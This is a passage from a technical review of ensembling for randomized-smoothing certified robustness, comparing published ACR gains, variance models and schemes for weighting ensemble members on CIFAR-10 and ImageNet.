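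Reducing the seed variance is still useful because it makes the result depend less on which network is trained. In the example, 69% of single networks certify the image at radius 0.5σ, and the large ensemble always does. At 1.5σ, 31% of single networks certify it, but the ensemble never does. Averaging the clean margins therefore helps at small radii and hurts at large ones. This averaging alone cannot raise the mean radius in the two-class model, for the same convexity reason that applies to averaging smoothed probabilities. Raising the mean radius in that model requires members that respond differently to the noise.

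Ensembling also reduces the seed variance of results across a test set. Horváth and colleagues evaluated 50 ResNet-20 networks at σ = 0.25, both individually and as ten ensembles of five. With Gaussian augmentation, the standard deviation of the ACR fell from 0.0046 for single networks to 0.0025 for ensembles. With consistency training, it fell from 0.0049 to 0.0017. These are reductions by factors of 1.8 and 2.9, while averaging five independent quantities would reduce their standard deviation by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The comparison is rough because the ACR is not an average of logits and ten ensembles give an imprecise estimate of spread.

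### Testing the model on 50 networks

To check their assumptions, Horváth and colleagues ran 50 ResNet-20 networks on 100 images with 1,000 noise draws per image. They compared the observed distributions and covariances with those of a Gaussian model. They report excellent agreement at σ = 0.25 and good agreement at a higher noise level, which is σ = 1.0 in their text but 0.5 in a figure caption.

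The assumption of local linearity fails at high noise. At σ = 0.25, the average change that noise caused in the logits was very close to zero, but at the higher level it varied much more widely, so the network's output on the original image was no longer a reliable center for its outputs on noisy copies. Han and colleagues derived a related bound on the error from treating a classifier with quadratic decision boundaries as linear. With two classes, this bound grows in proportion to the noise level and to the boundary's curvature relative to the gradient length.

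A simple repair is to define the clean part as the network's average output over the noise instead of its output on the original image. The noise part then has a mean of zero by definition, and Horváth and colleagues found that its distribution matched the model well at both noise levels. The variance formula does not change. At high σ, though, μ should be read as the average margin over noisy copies, and a large margin on the original image may be a poor predictor of the radius.

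The covariances between the two parts, used to test their independence, were very small at σ = 0.25. Under the second definition they were zero by definition, which is not evidence for the model. Zero covariance also doesn't imply independence. For example, networks with larger clean margins could still react more strongly to noise.

The most important assumption for ensembles is that the covariance between members has the same pattern as the covariance within one network. Horváth and colleagues checked this at σ = 0.25 for all 1,225 pairs of the 50 networks, and differences from the model were hard to see even in plots made to show them. This supports using a single ζ for each part, but the published values of ζ come from one image, one architecture and one training method. Large radii also depend on rare noise draws, since a radius of 3σ requires the base classifier to err on only about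 one noisy copy in 740. A distribution that looks Gaussian in a plot can still produce more or fewer of these errors than a Gaussian would.

For five members with ζ_p = 0.82, the two-class formula allows an ACR at most 8% higher than the average member's, apart from the effects of sampling and the maximum radius. The measured gains for the ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks were 15% with Gaussian augmentation and 5% with consistency training. The larger gain may be because many images have several close rivals, which can more than double the effect, as in the example above. The members may also be less correlated on other images than on the one used for the estimate. The model explains why small ensembles help and why the gains level off, but forecasting the ACR reliably would require estimates of ζ and the margins from many images.

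### Why images near the boundary gain most

Horváth and colleagues conclude that variance reduction helps most near the decision boundary. In their Chebyshev bound, removing a given amount of variance raises the guaranteed success probability more when the mean margin is small. Under the Gaussian formula, this holds for the success probability but not for the length of the radius. The table shows the effect of ten members with ζ = 0.5 in the two-class case:

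| Mean margin, in standard deviations of one network | Success probability, one network | Success probability, ten members | Radius, one network | Radius, ten members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.599 | 0.632 | 0.25σ | 0.34σ |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.750 | 0.50σ | 0.67σ |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.911 | 1.00σ | 1.35σ |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.996 | 2.00σ | 2.70σ |
| 3 | 0.9987 | 0.99997 | 3.00σ | 4.04σ |

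The success probability rises most for images a little less than one standard deviation from the boundary. Much closer to the boundary, the mean margin is so small that even the reduced noise often exceeds it. Much farther away, the network makes few errors that averaging could remove. The radius grows by the same percentage in every row, so the absolute increase is larger for images farther from the boundary. However, the 4.04σ in the bottom row is above CERTIFY's limit of 3.81σ for 100,000 draws.

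With several rival classes, an ensemble can also certify an image near the boundary that previously had no certificate. Suppose two rivals have independent margins, each with a mean of 0.45 standard deviations. The winning class then gets 45% of the votes, and the one-sided formula gives no certificate. The same ten members raise its share to 53%, enough for a small certificate, which a single network could not get from extra noise draws.

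### When the average favors the wrong class

All these gains require a positive mean margin for the true class. If the mean margin is negative, a smaller spread makes the error more consistent. In the two-class case with a mean margin of −0.5 standard deviations, a single network gives the true class 31% of the votes. An ensemble of ten members with ζ = 0.5 gives it 25%, and the certified radius of the wrong class grows from 0.50σ to 0.67σ.

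This reduces the ACR only when the single network happened to get the image right. If the single network was already wrong, both certificates count as zero. Suppose the clean margin has a mean of −0.5 across training seeds, and both its standard deviation and that of the noise are 1. About 31% of single networks then certify the true class, and the mean radius over all networks, with the wrong ones counted as zero, is 0.20σ. A very large ensemble with ζ_c = 0 always predicts the wrong class, so its radius counts as zero. Whether ensembling raises the ACR over a whole test set therefore depends on how many images have a mean margin that favors the true class.

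Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, proved a general version of this for averages of independent, identically distributed predictions. Under certain regularity conditions, adding members eventually reduces the classification error on an input if an infinitely large ensemble would classify it correctly, and eventually increases the error if it would not. They illustrated this with copies of a network that distinguishes melanomas from benign skin growths, each with a different random set of units switched off. Over 500 repetitions, accuracy rose with ensemble size on images that the infinite ensemble would classify correctly and fell on the others, with no clear trend across the whole test set.

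The theorem also applies to each noisy copy of an image separately, with the training seeds as the source of randomness. As the ensemble grows, its vote on each copy settles on the class that an infinitely large ensemble would choose. The ensemble's success probability approaches the share of noisy copies on which that choice is right. Ensembling helps on an image if this share is higher than a single network's success probability, and hurts if it is lower.

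Such drops in accuracy may not show up in the training loss. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, penalizes a network for giving the true class a low probability, and it is convex. Mattei and Garreau proved that the expected value of any convex loss function never increases as an ensemble gains members, and in their experiment cross-entropy fell even on images where accuracy got worse. If averaging makes a wrong prediction less confident, cross-entropy falls, but CERTIFY still counts a vote for the wrong class.

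## Measured gains over the best single network

The usual test compares an ensemble with its own strongest member, on the same images and with the same number of noise draws. The ensemble therefore uses more computation. Horváth and colleagues needed 4.1 hours on one graphics card to certify 500 CIFAR-10 images with a single ResNet-110, and 41 hours with an ensemble of ten. The gains in this section show how much extra networks help, but not whether they are the best use of the computation. The scores date from 2020 to 2022, so the differences between ensembles and single networks matter more than the absolute scores.

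For CIFAR-10, Horváth and colleagues chose the "strongest member" by ranking the networks on 500 test images that were not used for the results. This ranking was a weak predictor, so the "strongest member" is not always the strongest network on the images used for the results. Of their 50 ResNet-20 networks trained with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25, the top-ranked one had an ACR of 0.434 on those images, while the average network had 0.435. With consistency training, the top-ranked network had 0.528 and the average one 0.520. On ImageNet, they picked the best network on the test images themselves, which favors the single network.

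### Results for plain ensembles

The main experiment of Horváth and colleagues averaged the logits of ten ResNet-110 networks that differed only in their random seed. The table shows the ACR on CIFAR-10 for one network and for ten:

| Training method | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.450 to 0.541 (+20%) | 0.535 to 0.648 (+21%) | 0.532 to 0.607 (+14%) |
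| Consistency training | 0.546 to 0.583 (+7%) | 0.708 to 0.756 (+7%) | 0.778 to 0.809 (+4%) |
| SmoothAdv | 0.527 to 0.560 (+6%) | 0.707 to 0.730 (+3%) | 0.844 to 0.855 (+1%) |

The ensemble has the higher ACR in all nine cases, but the abstract overstates how consistent the gains are. It reports gains of 5% to 21% for ensembles of three to ten networks, but three of the nine are below 5%. One of these is the gain behind the record CIFAR-10 score of 0.86 that the abstract also cites, where the ensemble added only 0.011 to a single network's 0.844.

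Horváth and colleagues also report relative gains of up to 45% in certified accuracy. The 45% gain was with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.5 and radius 1.75, where certified accuracy rose from 6.6% to 9.6%, or from 33 images to 48. The largest gain in percentage points at that noise level was 7.8, from 22.0% to 29.8% at radius 1.0.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2020), another version of the SWEEN paper, reports a similar experiment with eight ResNet-110 networks, Gaussian augmentation and learned weights. At σ = 0.5, the average member had an ACR of 0.568, the best member 0.581 and the ensemble 0.691, a gain of 19% over the best member. The gains were 15% at σ = 0.25 and 10% at σ = 1.0. Two groups found similar gains for Gaussian-trained networks, with the smallest at the highest noise level in both experiments.

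Three networks were enough for clear gains on ImageNet. With ResNet-50 networks at σ = 1.0, Horváth and colleagues raised the ACR from 1.022 to 1.108 (8%) with consistency training and from 1.011 to 1.065 (5%) with SmoothAdv. With Gaussian augmentation, the ensemble reached 0.968, but the gain could be 11% or 13% because the main results give the single network 0.875, while the best of the three members in the appendix has 0.856. At σ = 0.5, Liu and colleagues raised the ACR from 0.727 to 0.816 (12%) with three Gaussian-trained networks.

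An ensemble can still do worse than its best member at some radii if the members are unequal. The three SmoothAdv networks on ImageNet, trained against attacks of different strengths, had certified accuracies of 40.6%, 39.4% and 32.0% at radius 0. Their ensemble reached 38.6%, two points below the best, but was ahead at radius 1.0 and beyond. A weaker member also hurt when networks trained by different methods were combined on CIFAR-10. A SmoothAdv network and a consistency-trained one, with ACRs of 0.542 and 0.546, reached 0.572 together, but adding a MACER network with an ACR of 0.518 reduced this to 0.567.

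Ensembles also improve certificates for other kinds of perturbation. Against an attacker who can change a limited number of input coordinates by any amount, an ensemble of three networks raised the ACR on ImageNet from 2.340 to 2.986, a 28% increase.

### Gain by number of networks

Horváth and colleagues measured the ACR of ResNet-20 ensembles with up to 50 members. The table gives each gain as a share of the gain from 50 networks, next to the share of the variance reduction that the variance model predicts:

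| Networks | Variance model | Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | Gaussian, σ = 1.0 | Consistency, σ = 0.25 | Consistency, σ = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 68% | 63% | 69% | 70% | 65% |
| 5 | 82% | 80% | 88% | 83% | 71% |
| 10 | 92% | 92% | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| Total gain from 50 | – | 0.083 (19%) | 0.059 (11%) | 0.023 (4%) | 0.031 (4%) |

The agreement is close, given that a change of 0.001 in ACR moves the consistency columns by three or four percentage points. It is also partly luck, because the ACR is not proportional to the variance and the smaller ensembles contained the networks that ranked highest on the held-out images. Three to five networks give most of the gain.

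With Gaussian augmentation, the mean ACR rose from 0.435 for 50 single networks to 0.499 for ten ensembles of five. With consistency training, it rose from 0.520 to 0.545. These gains are about 14 and 5 times the standard deviation between single networks, so lucky seeds cannot explain them. But all the networks were tested on the same 500 images, so the comparison does not rule out that these images happened to favor the ensembles.

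### Why networks trained for consistency gain less

Ensembling helps less when the individual networks are trained with a method that makes them more consistent, such as MACER. Liu and colleagues found that at σ = 0.5, an ensemble of six networks of different depths gained 18% over its best member with Gaussian augmentation, but 7% with MACER.

Even if these methods have already removed some of the variance, that alone would not explain the difference. In the two-class formula, a network with half the noise variance would gain the same percentage from averaging.

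This is partly because CERTIFY can report a radius of at most 1.9 at σ = 0.5, so an image with a radius of 1.75 can gain at most 9%. The single SmoothAdv network of Horváth and colleagues certified 23.4% of the images at 1.75, and these images contribute at least 0.41 (0.234 × 1.75) of its ACR of 0.707. More than half of its ACR therefore had almost no room to improve. For the Gaussian-trained network, the share is about a fifth.

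The ceiling on the certified radius cannot fully explain the small gains. At σ = 1.0 the ceiling is 3.8, and fewer than 15% of the images reach a radius of 2.5 with SmoothAdv or consistency training, yet the gains are even smaller. Another likely cause is that the members share errors, since averaging cannot correct the prediction for an image whose mean margin favors the wrong class. At σ = 0.5 the SmoothAdv network failed on 47.4% of the images at radius 0, and the ensemble failed on 47.6%.

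The members may also respond to noise more similarly. Horváth and colleagues estimated ζ only for Gaussian augmentation, so their results do not show whether this is true. Finally, consistency training may leave fewer images with several close rival classes, and a given reduction in variance helps most on those images.

### The disagreement over "marginal" gains

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, call the improvements from plain ensembles "usually negligible (usually less than 2%)" and use this to motivate training the members to differ. Yet in their own CIFAR-10 results, averaging three Gaussian-trained networks raises certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 47.4% to 53.6%.

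Their statement is correct as a count. They compare a single network with a plain average at 54 combinations of dataset, training method and radius, and the gain is below two percentage points in 37 of them. These small gains make up 18 of 22 cases on MNIST and 11 of 14 on ImageNet, but only 8 of 18 on CIFAR-10. MNIST leaves little room for improvement at small radii, since a single network already certifies 96.6% of the digits at radius 0.5. Half of the comparisons also use networks trained with SmoothAdv, which gain less from ensembling in the experiments of Horváth and colleagues too.

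The ensemble's measured gain depends on whether σ is held fixed. For each radius, Yang and colleagues report the best result over three noise levels, so a single network can narrow the gap by using more noise. At radius 1.25, a single Gaussian-trained network certifies 16.3% of CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5 and 18.3% with σ = 1.0. The ensemble does best with σ = 0.5, certifying 19.7%. The gain is 3.4 points at σ = 0.5 but only 1.4 points when each side uses its best σ. The smaller figure is the relevant one for someone who cares about a single radius and can train at any noise level.

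Most of the remaining difference comes from the number of networks. The table compares the three groups' gains in percentage points for Gaussian-trained ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10, all at σ = 0.5:

| Source | Networks | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Mean over eight radii |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
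| Liu and colleagues | 8 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Horváth and colleagues | 10 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

The variance model predicts that three networks should give about three quarters of the gain from ten, or 4.1 points on average. The measured gain of 3.3 points is not far below that, given the size of the test sets.

The groups also report gains differently. Horváth and colleagues describe a rise of three percentage points as 45%, a relative gain. Yang and colleagues describe a rise of 2.3 points, from 21.9% to 24.2%, as marginal, though it would be 11% in relative terms. They were also comparing it with a larger gain, since their diversity training raised the figure from 24.2% to 30.3%.

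Their certified accuracies are better evidence of what plain ensembles gain than their ACR values, which make the ensembles look weaker. For Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.5, they list an ACR of 0.595 for the single network and 0.621 for the ensemble, a gain of 4%. But the single network's certified accuracies imply an ACR of only about 0.56, while the ensemble's agree with its listed ACR, so the true gain was probably closer to 11%. For SmoothAdv at σ = 1.0, the listed ACR falls from 0.730 for the single network to 0.689 for the ensemble, even though the ensemble has the higher certified accuracy at every radius they report, up to 2.0.

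### What 500 test images can resolve

A share p measured on N randomly chosen images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). With 500 images, that is 2.2 percentage points when p is 50% and 1.3 points when p is 10%. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 images for CIFAR-10, which lowers the standard error at p = 50% to 1.6 points. For the ACR, the certified accuracies of Horváth and colleagues at σ = 0.5 imply a standard error of about 0.03 for the Gaussian-trained network and 0.04 for the SmoothAdv network.

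These figures apply to the score of one classifier. A comparison on the same images is more precise, because an image that both classifiers certify, or both fail on, adds nothing to the difference. What matters is how many images change in each direction. Horváth and colleagues do not report this, but two examples show the range:

- With Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, the ensemble certified 38 more images than the single network (7.6 points). If it gained 44 and lost 6, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, and the gain is more than five times as large.
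- With SmoothAdv at radius 1.0, it certified 8 more images (1.6 points). If it gained 8 and lost none, the standard error is 0.6 points and the gain is fairly secure. If it gained 18 and lost 10, the standard error is 1.1 points, and chance could easily explain the result.

The gains for Gaussian augmentation are therefore well beyond the noise, and independent groups found them too. The overall pattern of gains for consistency training is credible because the ACR rises at all three noise levels and in the repeated runs with different seeds. Ensembling probably also helps SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10, but the differences at single radii are often too small to interpret; at radius 0.5, for example, the ensemble was one image behind the best single network.

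### The criticism of ACR

Most of the headline gains are in ACR, which Sun and colleagues call a poor measure. They prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR. For example, a base classifier that always predicts "ship" is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10, and noise never changes its answer. CERTIFY gives it a radius of 3.81σ on every ship, so its ACR is 0.38σ, which grows without limit as σ increases. At σ = 2.3, its ACR would be 0.88, higher than any CIFAR-10 score in this section.

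Sun and colleagues also found that existing training methods raise the ACR while making networks less robust on hard inputs. They reached a state-of-the-art ACR on CIFAR-10 partly by discarding hard inputs during training. An ensemble's higher ACR might therefore come only from larger radii on images that were already easy.

They also object that the ACR depends on the number of noise draws. In the results of Horváth and colleagues, for example, ten times as many draws raised the ACR of a single consistency-trained network at σ = 0.5 from 0.708 to 0.752, nearly the ensemble's 0.756. The network's certified accuracy did not change at any reported radius up to 0.75. The extra draws mainly raised the largest radius that could be certified for the easiest images.

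Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the distribution of the success probability p_A instead. The published certified accuracies already contain much of it, since a certified radius of r corresponds to a lower bound of Φ(r/σ) on the success probability. The table translates the CIFAR-10 results of Horváth and colleagues at σ = 0.5 in this way. It gives the percentage of images that each classifier labels correctly with at least the stated success probability, for one network and for ten:

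| Success probability at least | Gaussian augmentation | Consistency training | SmoothAdv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 65.8 to 69.0 | 63.2 to 65.0 | 52.6 to 52.4 |
| 0.69 | 54.2 to 60.4 | 54.8 to 59.0 | 47.6 to 48.6 |
| 0.84 | 42.2 to 49.8 | 48.8 to 49.4 | 46.0 to 45.8 |
| 0.977 | 22.0 to 29.8 | 36.0 to 38.6 | 37.2 to 38.8 |
| 0.9987 | 10.8 to 15.0 | 22.4 to 26.2 | 28.0 to 30.4 |

The criticism applies to the three training methods to different degrees. With Gaussian augmentation, the ensemble certifies more images at every threshold, including images the single network could not certify at all. The pattern is the same but weaker with consistency training. With SmoothAdv, almost all of the gain is in the bottom two rows, so the higher ACR comes from images the single network already handled well.

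Certified accuracies don't show how ensembling affects images with a success probability below one half. Under the variance model, ensembling should lower that probability further for many of them. Testing this would require the full distribution that Sun and colleagues ask for.

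## Choosing the weights of the members

In a weighted ensemble, only the ratios between the members' weights matter, because doubling every weight leaves the top class unchanged. Equal weights are the usual choice. Unequal weights should help when some members are better than others, or when some make the same errors.

### The best weights for Gaussian margins

Take one image, one rival class and k trained networks. Over the noise, the members' margins have means μ = (μ₁, …, μ_k) and a covariance matrix Σ, whose entries are the covariances between pairs of members. With weights w, the ensemble's margin has mean wᵀμ and variance wᵀΣw. If the margins are jointly Gaussian, the two-class radius is

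R = σwᵀμ/√(wᵀΣw).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, (wᵀμ)² is at most (wᵀΣw)(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ), and the two are equal exactly when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. The best weights and the resulting radius are therefore

w ∝ Σ⁻¹μ and R = σ√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ).

A member gets more weight if its mean margin is large, and less if its margin fluctuates a lot or is correlated with the other members' margins. When all members have the same mean, variance and pairwise correlation, the best weights are equal. The members of a seed ensemble differ on any single image but are similar across a whole dataset, so if one set of weights is used for all images, those weights should be close to equal.

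Yang and colleagues derive the same ratio without using noise. They prove that a weighted ensemble is robust at radius r if the length of its weighted gradient is at most its weighted margin divided by r, minus a term for the members' curvature. For linear members the curvature term is zero, so the ensemble is robust up to a radius equal to its weighted margin divided by the length of its weighted gradient. The Gaussian formula gives the same radius for a linear classifier.

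Each rival class has its own μ and Σ, so any fixed set of weights is a compromise between rival classes as well as between images.

### Two members of unequal strength

For two members, let r₁ and r₂ be their separate radii in units of σ, and ρ the correlation between their margins. If the margins have equal variance, the best weights are proportional to r₁ − ρr₂ and r₂ − ρr₁. The weaker member, with radius r₂, gets a positive weight only if r₂/r₁ is larger than ρ. The table shows this for members with radii of 1.5σ and 1.0σ, without allowing negative weights:

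| Correlation | Best weights | Radius, best weights | Radius, equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% and 40% | 1.80σ | 1.77σ |
| 0.2 | 65% and 35% | 1.66σ | 1.61σ |
| 0.5 | 80% and 20% | 1.53σ | 1.44σ |
| 0.82 | 100% and 0% | 1.50σ | 1.31σ |

At a correlation of 0.5, the weaker member still helps if it gets a fifth of the weight, but with equal weights the ensemble does worse than its stronger member alone. At 0.82, which Horváth and colleagues estimated for networks that differ only in their seed, the weaker member doesn't help at any weight because its errors are too similar to the stronger member's.

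Optimizing the weights gains little when the members are almost equally strong. With radii of 1.05σ and 0.95σ and a correlation of 0.82, equal weights give a radius of 1.048σ, and the best weights (75% and 25%) give 1.061σ, an improvement of 1.3%. If an estimation error swaps the two weights, the radius falls to 1.010σ, which is 3.7% below the result for equal weights, so estimated weights can easily do worse than equal ones.

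### Weights that minimize the variance

Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, extended the variance model to members from different training methods and used it to choose weights. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who introduced SWEEN.) They start from the Chebyshev bound on the success probability:

p_A ≥ 1 − Σᵢ Var(z̄ᵢ)/eᵢ².

Let z̄ᵢ be the ensemble's margin over rival i, and let eᵢ be the smallest mean margin that any member has over that rival. Because eᵢ does not depend on the weights, non-negative weights are chosen to minimize Σᵢ Var(z̄ᵢ)/eᵢ².

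Replacing the ensemble's mean margin with the smallest member's makes the bound simpler, but a member's larger mean margin then no longer increases its weight. With the actual weighted mean in the denominator, the best weights for a single rival would again be Σ⁻¹μ. Suppose member A has a mean margin of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4, member B has a mean of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their correlation is 0.5. Their radii are 1.5σ and 1.0σ. Minimizing the variance puts all the weight on B, the weaker member, for a radius of 1.0σ. Equal weights are optimal here and give 1.53σ.

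The published solution for two members also has a sign error. If the variances are b and d and the covariance is v, the first weight should be (d − v)/(b + d − 2v), but the printed formula amounts to (d + v)/(b + d + 2v). For positive covariances, the error moves the weights closer together. With b = 1, d = 0.5 and v = 0.4, the first weight should be 0.14, but the printed formula gives 0.39. Choosing weights for more than two members is a convex problem, because the variance is a convex function of the weights, and standard solvers can handle it for any realistic number of members. Liu, Hoang and colleagues stop at two because they consider the general problem non-convex and intractable.

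The experiments used two CIFAR-10 networks trained the same way, at σ = 0.25. For each image, the algorithm estimates the variances from ten noisy copies of the image and ten altered versions of each network. Each altered version has small random changes to 30% of the network's parameters, which imitate training with a different seed.

| Base classifier | ACR | Accuracy at radius 0 | Seconds per image |
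| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 0.554 | 76.0% | 8.9 |
| Two networks, max-margin | 0.567 | 75.4% | 19.6 |
| Two networks, equal weights | 0.572 | 76.0% | 18.0 |
| Two networks, computed weights | 0.576 | 76.6% | 26.3 |

Most of the gain of up to 4% that Liu, Hoang and colleagues report comes from averaging. Equal weights add 0.018 to the ACR, and the computed weights add another 0.004, which is too small a difference to be sure of on 500 images. The extra time for the computed weights would have been almost enough to run a third network, and their ensemble of three such networks reached an ACR of 0.583.

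Computing weights for each image also changes what the certificate covers. Their robustness theorem allows weights that depend on the input, which is sound if the ensemble recomputes them on every noisy copy by a fixed rule, since it then still assigns one class to each point. That would take 200 extra network runs per noise draw, and the reported times are far too short, so they evidently computed the weights once per image. The certificate then holds only for the ensemble with those particular weights. On a perturbed image the algorithm would choose other weights, and the prediction could change within the certified radius, much as in the cascades that Mangal and colleagues attacked. The algorithm also needs the true label, which is unavailable for a new image.

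### Ensembles of differently trained networks

Liu, Hoang and colleagues also argue for mixed-model ensembles, whose members come from different training methods. If networks from different methods have a lower covariance than networks from the same method, mixing them reduces the variance further. Their members include AdvMacer networks, a new type trained with MACER's penalty on the adversarial examples of SmoothAdv. The table gives the ACR on CIFAR-10:

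| Members | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 MACER | 0.518 | 0.682 | 0.768 |
| 1 SmoothAdv | 0.541 | 0.735 | 0.758 |
| 1 AdvMacer | 0.554 | 0.742 | 0.794 |
| 3 SmoothAdv | 0.576 | 0.777 | 0.801 |
| 3 AdvMacer | 0.583 | 0.772 | 0.805 |
| 1 AdvMacer, 2 SmoothAdv | 0.572 | 0.783 | 0.810 |
| 2 AdvMacer, 1 MACER | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.801 |
| 1 AdvMacer, 2 MACER | 0.570 | 0.723 | 0.760 |

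Mixing AdvMacer with SmoothAdv raises ACR over the better unmixed ensemble by 0.006 at σ = 0.5 and 0.005 at σ = 1.0, but lowers it by 0.011 at σ = 0.25. On the house-number dataset SVHN, no mixture beats an ensemble of three AdvMacer networks. The evidence that mixing helps is therefore weak, and ACR alone does not show whether mixing lowered the covariance.

Adding MACER networks at σ = 0.5 lowers the ACR below that of a single AdvMacer network, although it raises accuracy at radius 0 from 58.4% to as much as 65.0%. At σ = 1.0, the ensemble with two MACER networks has a lower ACR than a single network of either type. Unequal weights could clearly help here, since giving the MACER networks zero weight would restore the AdvMacer network's ACR of 0.794. Horváth and colleagues could likewise have given zero weight to the MACER network that weakened their mixed ensemble. Neither group tried other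 weights on its mixed ensembles.

### Learning the weights from data

SWEEN learns one set of weights for all images. Liu and colleagues train the members and freeze them. They then add Gaussian noise to a second set of images and choose the non-negative weights, summing to 1, that minimize the ensemble's cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 they held out 2,000 training images for this step. On ImageNet they reused a thousandth of the members' training images, which could favor members that had overfitted.

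For an image with true class y, the cross-entropy is −log(w₁p₁ + … + w_kp_k), where p₁ to p_k are the members' probabilities for y. The sum is linear in the weights and −log is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Because there are only three to eight weights, the optimization takes about 90 seconds.

In their theory, Liu and colleagues average each member's probabilities over the noise before computing the loss. In practice, they compute the loss on each noisy copy because this is faster and worked about as well. The practical loss also fits the certificate better, because it can favor members that err on different copies, and such members increase CERTIFY's count. Suppose two members each give the true class a probability of 0.9 on half of the noisy copies and 0.2 on the other half. The averaged probability is 0.55 whether they fail on the same copies or on opposite ones,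 so the theoretical loss is 0.60 either way. The practical loss is 0.86 if they fail on the same copies and 0.60 if they fail on opposite ones.

### What the two theorems promise

Liu and colleagues prove two results for ensembles whose members are drawn independently from a training procedure. Both compare the ensemble with the best mixture, which is the best weighted average over all the networks the procedure could produce.

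The first result, already described for the expected certified radius, holds for the average of any function γ(radius) with bounded slope. This average is called the "robustness index". If a best mixture exists, K = O(1/ε⁴) members are enough to bring the index within ε of the best mixture's with probability at least 1 − η, so halving ε can require 16 times as many members. The result does not cover certified accuracy at a fixed radius, because γ then jumps from 0 to 1.

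The second result shows that fitting the weights brings the ensemble's expected loss within ε of the best mixture's if K is large enough, the number of images grows as K²/ε², and the number of noise draws per image grows as log(K × number of images)/ε². The proof requires a bounded loss, but cross-entropy, the loss used in the experiments, is unbounded when the true class can have a probability near zero.

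Neither result says much about small ensembles. For the first, the proof requires

K > 256L⁴B²M(1 + √(2 ln(1/η)))²/ε⁴,

where M is the number of classes, L bounds how steeply the index depends on the class probabilities, and B, which is at least 1, measures how far the best mixture departs from the training procedure's own distribution. With ten classes, η = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and the optimistic values L = B = 1, this comes to about 300 million members. One step of the proof needs at least 119 members whatever the value of ε. These numbers are sufficient, not necessary, so small ensembles may still do well, but the theorems give no reason to expect it.

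The best mixture is also an easy target, because it averages probabilities over the noise, and with one-sided radii such an average cannot have a higher ACR than the best single network.

### SWEEN-3 and SWEEN-6

The main experiments used members of different depths. SWEEN-3 combines ResNet-20, ResNet-26 and ResNet-32, and SWEEN-6 adds ResNet-50, ResNet-80 and ResNet-110. The table compares each ensemble's ACR on CIFAR-10 with that of its best member:

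| Training | σ | Best of three to SWEEN-3 | Best of six to SWEEN-6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.25 | 0.470 to 0.520 (+11%) | 0.491 to 0.560 (+14%) |
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.5 | 0.556 to 0.630 (+13%) | 0.574 to 0.680 (+18%) |
| Gaussian augmentation | 1.0 | 0.555 to 0.595 (+7%) | 0.563 to 0.626 (+11%) |
| MACER | 0.25 | 0.529 to 0.558 (+5%) | 0.540 to 0.578 (+7%) |
| MACER | 0.5 | 0.685 to 0.727 (+6%) | 0.701 to 0.751 (+7%) |
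| MACER | 1.0 | 0.793 to 0.796 (+0.4%) | 0.793 to 0.816 (+3%) |

On ImageNet, an ensemble of ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 raised the ACR at σ = 0.5 by 8%, from 0.726 to 0.781. An ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks raised it by 12%, so any variety gained from mixing depths did not make up for the two weaker members.

Liu and colleagues report no results with equal weights, so these gains combine the effects of averaging and weighting. A rough comparison suggests that averaging accounts for nearly all of the gain. With Gaussian augmentation, Horváth and colleagues gained 12% at σ = 0.25 and 8% at σ = 1.0 from three equally weighted ResNet-20 networks, slightly more than SWEEN-3 gained from three small networks with learned weights.

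### Equal against learned weights

A direct test needs the same members with both kinds of weights. Horváth and colleagues ran one on their ten ResNet-110 networks at σ = 0.25, learning the weights on separate held-out images. The table sets their results beside those for the two AdvMacer networks:

| Source | Members | ACR gain from equal-weight averaging | Further change from unequal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
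| Horváth and colleagues | 10, Gaussian augmentation | +0.091 | −0.003 |
| Horváth and colleagues | 10, consistency training | +0.037 | −0.004 |
| Liu, Hoang and colleagues | 2, AdvMacer | +0.018 | +0.004 |

The learned weights of Horváth and colleagues changed the certified accuracy by at most four images in 500 at every radius. A small effect is expected, because all three rows are seed ensembles, for which the Gaussian formula predicts nearly equal weights. These results are a good reason to use equal weights for seed ensembles, but they don't show whether learned weights would help when members clearly differ in quality, where the formula predicts larger benefits.

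### Geometric-median and robust-weighted voting

In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) tested two other rules on ensembles of five deliberately different networks. Each member learns from noisy images to reproduce a teacher network's class probabilities, softened to a different degree for each member. The full method, CEAR, also trains the members at different noise levels, up to 50% above or below a common value, while a reduced version, CEAR⁻, omits this variation.

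The robust-weighted rule averages the members' probabilities with weights proportional to each member's certified accuracy on validation images. It ignores the correlation between members. In the earlier example with radii of 1.5σ and 1.0σ, weights proportional to the radii (60% and 40%) are optimal if the members are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.82, the same weights give a radius of 1.36σ, less than the stronger member's 1.5σ.

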